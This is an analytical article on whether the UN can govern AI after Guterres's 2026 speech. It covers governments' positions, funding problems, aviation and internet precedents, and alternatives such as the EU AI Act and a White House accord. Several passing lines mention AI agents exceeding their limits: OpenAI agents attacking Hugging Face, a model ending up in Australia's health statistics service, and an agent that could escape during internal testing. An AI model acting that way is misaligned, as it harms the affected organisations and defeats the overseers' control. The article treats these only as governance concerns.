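"Just as with the atom back then, the international community must now regulate AI," Barrot said. The history of nuclear regulation is less encouraging than he implied. The General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to deal with atomic energy, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan and the commission achieved nothing. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not open for signature until 1968, when there were already five nuclear powers.

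Liberia, one of the Council's ten elected members, sided with those who wanted action. Its ambassador, Lewis G. Brown II, said, "We must not allow the cost of today's hesitation to become tomorrow's catastrophe." In 2023, Russia's representative had questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all.

Xinhua's report of the meeting lists many proposals but no decisions on them. This is normal for a briefing, where the Council hears invited speakers and then prepared statements from its members. After Kratsios's speech, global controls on AI had little chance of getting into a Council resolution, which the United States could veto, or a formal statement by the Council's president, which all fifteen members must agree to.

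### Who backed Guterres's own proposals?

Guterres got the clearest support on protecting children. Macron told the Assembly, "We must act now to protect our children and our young people," and governments disagree less about this subject than about any other in AI. But supporting the aim is much easier than requiring independent testing of every chatbot a child can open, as Guterres had proposed in July.

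Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy shared Guterres's fear about AI weapons but called for a different remedy, an end to the war. He told the Assembly there was "already a real possibility" that AI would begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, and said, "we need peace before we reach that point." ABC News did not quote him asking for a ban. Ukraine depends on drones to hold off a larger army, so it would find it hard to be the first to give up a useful kind of drone.

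Guterres's requests to share safety information and cooperate on testing got more support from the executives than from governments. Altman, Amodei and Delangue all asked for a system for reporting or disclosing incidents. Among governments, the most practical step was the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to set up later that week. The channel covers only two countries, but their companies build nearly all frontier models. The agreement suggests that Trump objects more to a worldwide authority than to dealing with another government about AI.

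The United Kingdom came closest to supporting the AI Risk Management Framework, since common safety standards would be a large part of it. But Burnham and Miliband planned to pursue those standards through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027. The G20 can negotiate faster than 193 countries, and it includes the United States, China, India, Brazil, France and South Korea. It also works by consensus, so the United States can block an agreement there too. Most UN members have no G20 seat of their own and would be asked to adopt standards that others had written. Guterres would get part of what he proposed, but without the universal participation he wanted.

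Nobody took up responsible pacing. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, came nearest when he told the Assembly, "We can compete, cooperate or slow down," but he chose cooperation. Macron was joining the AI race, which Trump intended to win. Altman and Amodei had both publicly called for a slower pace less than two weeks earlier, but in Xinhua's account of their briefings, neither asked the Security Council for a slowdown.

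## Is the UN the right body to govern AI?

The UN is probably the best place for governments to agree on the evidence about AI, and it gives every country a say. It is badly suited to testing or licensing frontier models because it lacks the staff and money. The US government fears that the UN would have too much control over AI, while supporters of an international AI agency complain that it has almost none. Many of the detailed arguments predate the September speech and concern earlier UN plans, though officials repeated some of them that week.

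### Innovation, censorship and sovereignty

A year before Guterres's speech, the United States told the Security Council that overregulation could stifle innovation and concentrate power further, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. Trump repeated the point about innovation in 2026. The concern about power is that compliance costs could drive out small companies and leave the market to those Guterres considers too powerful.

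Europe's 2018 privacy law offers some evidence for this. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen et al., 2022) found that the law drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and that launches of new ones fell by half. Some of the apps that disappeared had probably been misusing people's data, but it is unlikely that all of them had.

On the other hand, a company that sells in 100 countries would rather pass one test than 100. Oweke argues in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global* that the existing patchwork of AI rules can create harm across borders, and a common standard could exempt small developers. These points answer the objection to testing well, but they are a weaker answer to the objection to responsible pacing, which may well mean slowing something down. The industry is divided over whether that would be bad. Some developers have called for a slowdown,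 while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

Another fear is that authoritarian governments would write the rules. Lauren Lovelace, a US diplomat, told the Assembly in February 2026 that Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that such governments might influence. The UN's cybercrime convention, which Russia initiated and the Assembly adopted in December 2024, shows why people worry. It lets one country ask another for electronic evidence about any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, which in some countries includes insulting the ruler. But democracies also took part in the negotiations, and a government can refuse a request if it believes the aim is to punish someone for their political opinions.

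Guterres gave these critics an argument on 24 November, when he told the Security Council that AI had "turbocharged the spread of falsehoods" and listed this as one of three risks to peace, Xinhua reported. A rule against falsehoods requires someone to decide what is false, and many governments would welcome that power. The safest approach is to limit any UN rules to dangers that don't depend on what people say, such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Most of Guterres's requests about frontier AI would fit within that limit, but he has not proposed it.

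American officials pressed the sovereignty objection hardest after the speech. Kratsios told the Security Council on 23 September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reported that Washington had already argued in 2025 that the UN was the wrong venue and that countries should control their own AI policies. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* welcomed that speech as notice that the UN would not dictate American policy.

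Russia took a similar line at the 2026 meeting. According to 谭, its deputy ambassador said that each country should decide its own controls on AI and that any dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. This is hard to reconcile with the fear that authoritarian governments would steer a UN regulator, because Russia, one of the governments that might do so, does not want such a regulator.

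A country that joins a treaty is using its sovereignty, and most countries have little control over frontier AI to give up. Australia, for example, had no say in the OpenAI exercise that ended with a model inside its health statistics service. An international rule on testing would give Australia slightly more control over what happens on its own computers, while slightly reducing the United States' control over its companies. Sovereignty is therefore an understandable reason for the United States to object, but a weaker one for other countries.

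### Slow, divided and short of money

Those who doubt the UN's capacity to govern AI first point out that it is slow. Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*, written after the Security Council's 2025 debate on AI, says many UN processes date from "an era of telegrams". Council members also disagreed about whether the Council should deal with AI. Some wanted it to anticipate new threats, while others preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that when Slovenia organised a joint statement on AI that December, only its fellow EU members France, Denmark and Greece supported it.

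World Politics Review cites Ukraine, Gaza and rising carbon emissions as evidence that the UN often looks powerless. But wars that involve a permanent member of the Security Council or its close ally are the hardest cases for the UN. No country has a Security Council-style veto in the UN's technical agencies, and some of them work quite well.

That is roughly why some sceptics would rather leave AI to existing bodies. Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that a single AI agency would be too broad to handle such different problems, and that the UN should update the institutions it has. This makes sense for AI inside a product that an agency already covers, such as an aircraft or a medical scanner, but it leaves a gap for general-purpose models. People can use the same model to help a hospital or attack a bank, and no existing UN agency is responsible for it.

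*The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (Kerry, 2024), a response to a leaked report by Guterres's advisory body, argues that the UN should have a smaller role, concentrating on access and training and leaving the rest to fast-growing networks of governments and experts. *Should the UN govern global AI?* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that many groups should take part in governing AI and revise the rules as they learn. This advice looks less sufficient after the events of 2026, because the networks existed by then and did not stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

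Money is a harder problem to solve. The United States is supposed to pay 22% of the UN's regular budget, or about $759 million of the $3.45 billion budget for 2026. Stimson Center's *How to Deal With Trump at UNGA 80* says Trump's hostility to the organisation is most concrete in US payments. Members ended 2025 owing a record $1.57 billion, and in January Guterres warned them of "imminent financial collapse". An accounting rule makes this worse by requiring the UN to credit unspent money back to its members, even if it was unspent because they never paid it.

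An AI overseer would be cheap by comparison. The British AI Security Institute's £66 million a year is roughly $88 million, or about 2.5% of the UN's regular budget. Giving testers a steady income would be harder. A team that has to stop work every autumn because a large member state hasn't paid will miss several model releases, and its best people will leave for AI companies that already pay far more.

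Voluntary donations would bring in money sooner but would give donors more control. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Trump administration prefers targeted, conditional funding to general support, partly to reduce the discretion of international officials. The UN's AI bodies could therefore receive plenty of money for training courses but none for research on loss of control. An overseer that relied on American donations to test American models would also risk losing funding the next year whenever a model failed.

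American critics also say it is unfair that the United States pays too much for an organisation in which China and Russia hold vetoes, according to Fox News' *United Nations holds emergency Security Council meeting after Russian strike*. The United States has a veto too, so the veto system protects American interests at least as much as it constrains them.

The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) recommends a roadmap to set the Global Dialogue's priorities and the order of its work. This would make the UN's existing two-day annual meeting more productive, but it would not provide anyone to examine AI models.

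### Two precedents: aircraft and the internet

Civil aviation is the best evidence that a UN body can govern a technology. Fifty-two governments signed a convention in Chicago in 1944 that led to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 members. An elected council adopts its technical standards by a two-thirds vote, and no country has a veto. A government that does not follow a standard has to tell the others.

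ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, audits how well each country supervises aviation, and other countries act on what it finds. It cannot ground an airline or fine a government. In June 2015 it publicly flagged serious problems with Thailand's safety oversight. That December the United States downgraded its own rating of Thailand, which barred Thai airlines from opening new American routes. Thailand set up a new regulator and began certifying its airlines again, and ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017. The pressure on Thailand came from limits on access to large markets, imposed by governments that trusted ICAO's standard and audit.

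This could work for AI without the Security Council, but ICAO's record suggests that the process could be too slow. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, a requirement for airlines to track aircraft at least every 15 minutes over oceans did not apply until November 2018. The rule was fairly simple and hardly anyone opposed it, but it still took 56 months, long enough for a frontier model to be superseded several times.

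ICAO set aviation standards for years before the Soviet Union joined in 1970, so a standard can be useful before every great power accepts it. But airliners are easier to inspect than AI services, because they have to land in the countries they serve, while an AI company can reach foreign customers without sending anything physical for officials to examine.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), another UN agency, had much less success with the internet. In December 2012, governments met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Russia, China and several Arab states proposed more government control over the internet, then withdrew the plan, but the final package still touched on spam and internet policy. The American delegation, led by Terry Kramer, refused to sign, as did the United Kingdom. In all, 89 states signed and 55 did not. The internet continued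 to run largely on standards written by engineers and private organisations.

The ITU had the capacity to do the job, with experienced staff and a long record of setting telephone and radio standards. But governments disagreed about what the rules were for, and the country with the most important internet companies could refuse to accept them. Global governance of AI has the same weakness today, since the United States has most of the leading developers and opposes it.

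Which precedent AI follows probably depends on the rule. Governments have a reasonable chance of agreeing on a common test for hacking ability, because a model that breaks into hospitals could harm any country, just as every country has citizens on aeroplanes. A common rule on what chatbots may say about politics would split governments, as the 2012 telecoms treaty did in Dubai.

### Is Guterres asking for too little?

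Some critics think principles and dialogue are much too weak. On the day the Global Dialogue opened in July, Chesterman and Hall (2026) called for an international AI agency in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, arguing that the technology was too important to leave to a handful of companies or powerful states. PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) made the related complaint that the UN attends to the demand for AI and neglects the supply side, where it should provide oversight and evaluation.

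Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026) criticised the Scientific Panel in April for lacking focus on artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that can match people at most mental tasks. The Panel's September brief on losing control of AI agents partly addresses this criticism, but not the call for concrete global measures, which the Panel has no power to adopt.

After the September speech, Bengio asked the Security Council for licensing of frontier AI, which is stricter than anything Guterres requested. Some governments also want more than Guterres requested. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that, before the general debate, the heads of over 20 governments, most of them in Europe, called for binding rules to keep advanced AI safe. Neither the United States nor China supported the call.

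These critics can point out that by early December 2026, governments had held many meetings on AI but had not agreed on international "red lines", things that AI must never do. Maria Ressa had presented a call for such red lines to the General Assembly in September 2025, before she became co-chair of the Scientific Panel. More than 200 prominent people had signed the call, which asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026.

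Guterres's best defence is that weak agreements sometimes become strong ones. In March 1985, governments signed a convention in Vienna to protect the ozone layer that did not limit any chemicals. Thirty months later, with UN help, they agreed in Montreal on binding cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals. But the largest American producer of those chemicals expected to be able to sell substitutes, and frontier AI companies have nothing to sell in place of more capable models.

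Only member states can create a stronger agency, as Guterres acknowledged in 2023. The United States voted against even appointing 40 scientists who would have no power over anyone. The critics are right that dialogue will not stop a dangerous model, but writing more powers into a UN charter for AI would achieve little if the main developers' governments refused to join.

### What else could govern AI?

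Five alternatives already exist in some form. The table compares them with the UN's AI bodies as they stood in early December 2026.

| Forum | Who takes part? | Whom does it bind? | How fast can it act? | Can it enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN AI bodies | All 193 members | Nobody | Yearly meetings, with briefs in between | No |
| US–China agreement | Two governments | Those two, politically | Weeks or months | Only by retaliation |
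| Group of willing states | More than 20 governments so far | Nobody yet; members if they sign a treaty | Perhaps one or two years | Through national laws and markets |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Nobody | Weeks or months per test | No |
| EU AI Act | 27 countries | Developers that sell in the EU | Years to write, months to apply | Yes, with fines and bans |
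| White House accord | Large US technology companies | Signatories, but not legally | Immediately | No |

An agreement between the United States and China would be the most valuable of the five if it ever contained limits, because it would cover most frontier developers. So far it consists of talks, a planned channel for incidents and a promise to share testing methods. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that more than a week after the two leaders met in Shenzhen in November, neither government had explained how their understanding on human control of military AI would work.

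Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) identified one reason for the caution. Both countries are testing how well frontier models can hack, possibly for use against each other, which makes it hard for either to call for restraint. A deal between them could also leave out the other 191 UN members. For instance, they might agree not to use AI to attack each other's power grids without extending that protection to other countries.

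A group of willing states can act without US or Chinese approval and admit others later. Its power would come from its members' buying power. If the countries that wanted binding measures all refused to buy models that had failed an agreed test, developers would have to weigh the cost of passing against the loss of much of the European market. The United States has also said it prefers to work with like-minded nations, but it wants them to adopt American AI, so smaller countries could have to choose between two groups.

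The network of national AI safety institutes has the technical staff that the UN lacks. It began in November 2024 with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and its members have run several joint tests. The founders included only one African country, Kenya, and did not include China. The network comes closest to the arrangement Kerry wanted and is useful for working out how to test a model, but it cannot make a company submit a model for testing or act on a bad result.

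EU law is the strongest option for enforcement. The AI Act applies to general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever their developers are based. The maximum fine for those developers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. Even companies that dislike the rules may apply them everywhere, because maintaining a separate European model is expensive.

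The Act has gaps where some of the worst risks lie. It excludes military uses and most research and testing before a model goes on sale, so it might not cover an agent that escapes during an internal test. A developer can also keep its newest model out of Europe. The United States has threatened tariffs over European digital rules, and countries outside the EU have no vote on rules that affect the products they use.

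Company commitments are the quickest to arrange. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump and the heads or founders of several large companies signed an accord at the White House on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI were represented. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them and a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

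Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it. *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, though the accord's text says that turning its steps into law "may make sense" over time. External audits would be a real improvement if the auditors could publish their findings. A company that lied to the public about its controls might face action under American consumer protection law, but one that openly dropped them probably would not.

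The alternatives would achieve more together than separately, much as ICAO relies on national regulators. Safety institutes could write a test for hacking ability, and the Global Dialogue could let countries without an institute challenge it before governments adopted it. The EU and other large markets could then bar models that failed. This would need neither a Security Council vote nor American consent, though the US could make it expensive with tariffs. It also wouldn't cover models that companies never offer for sale.
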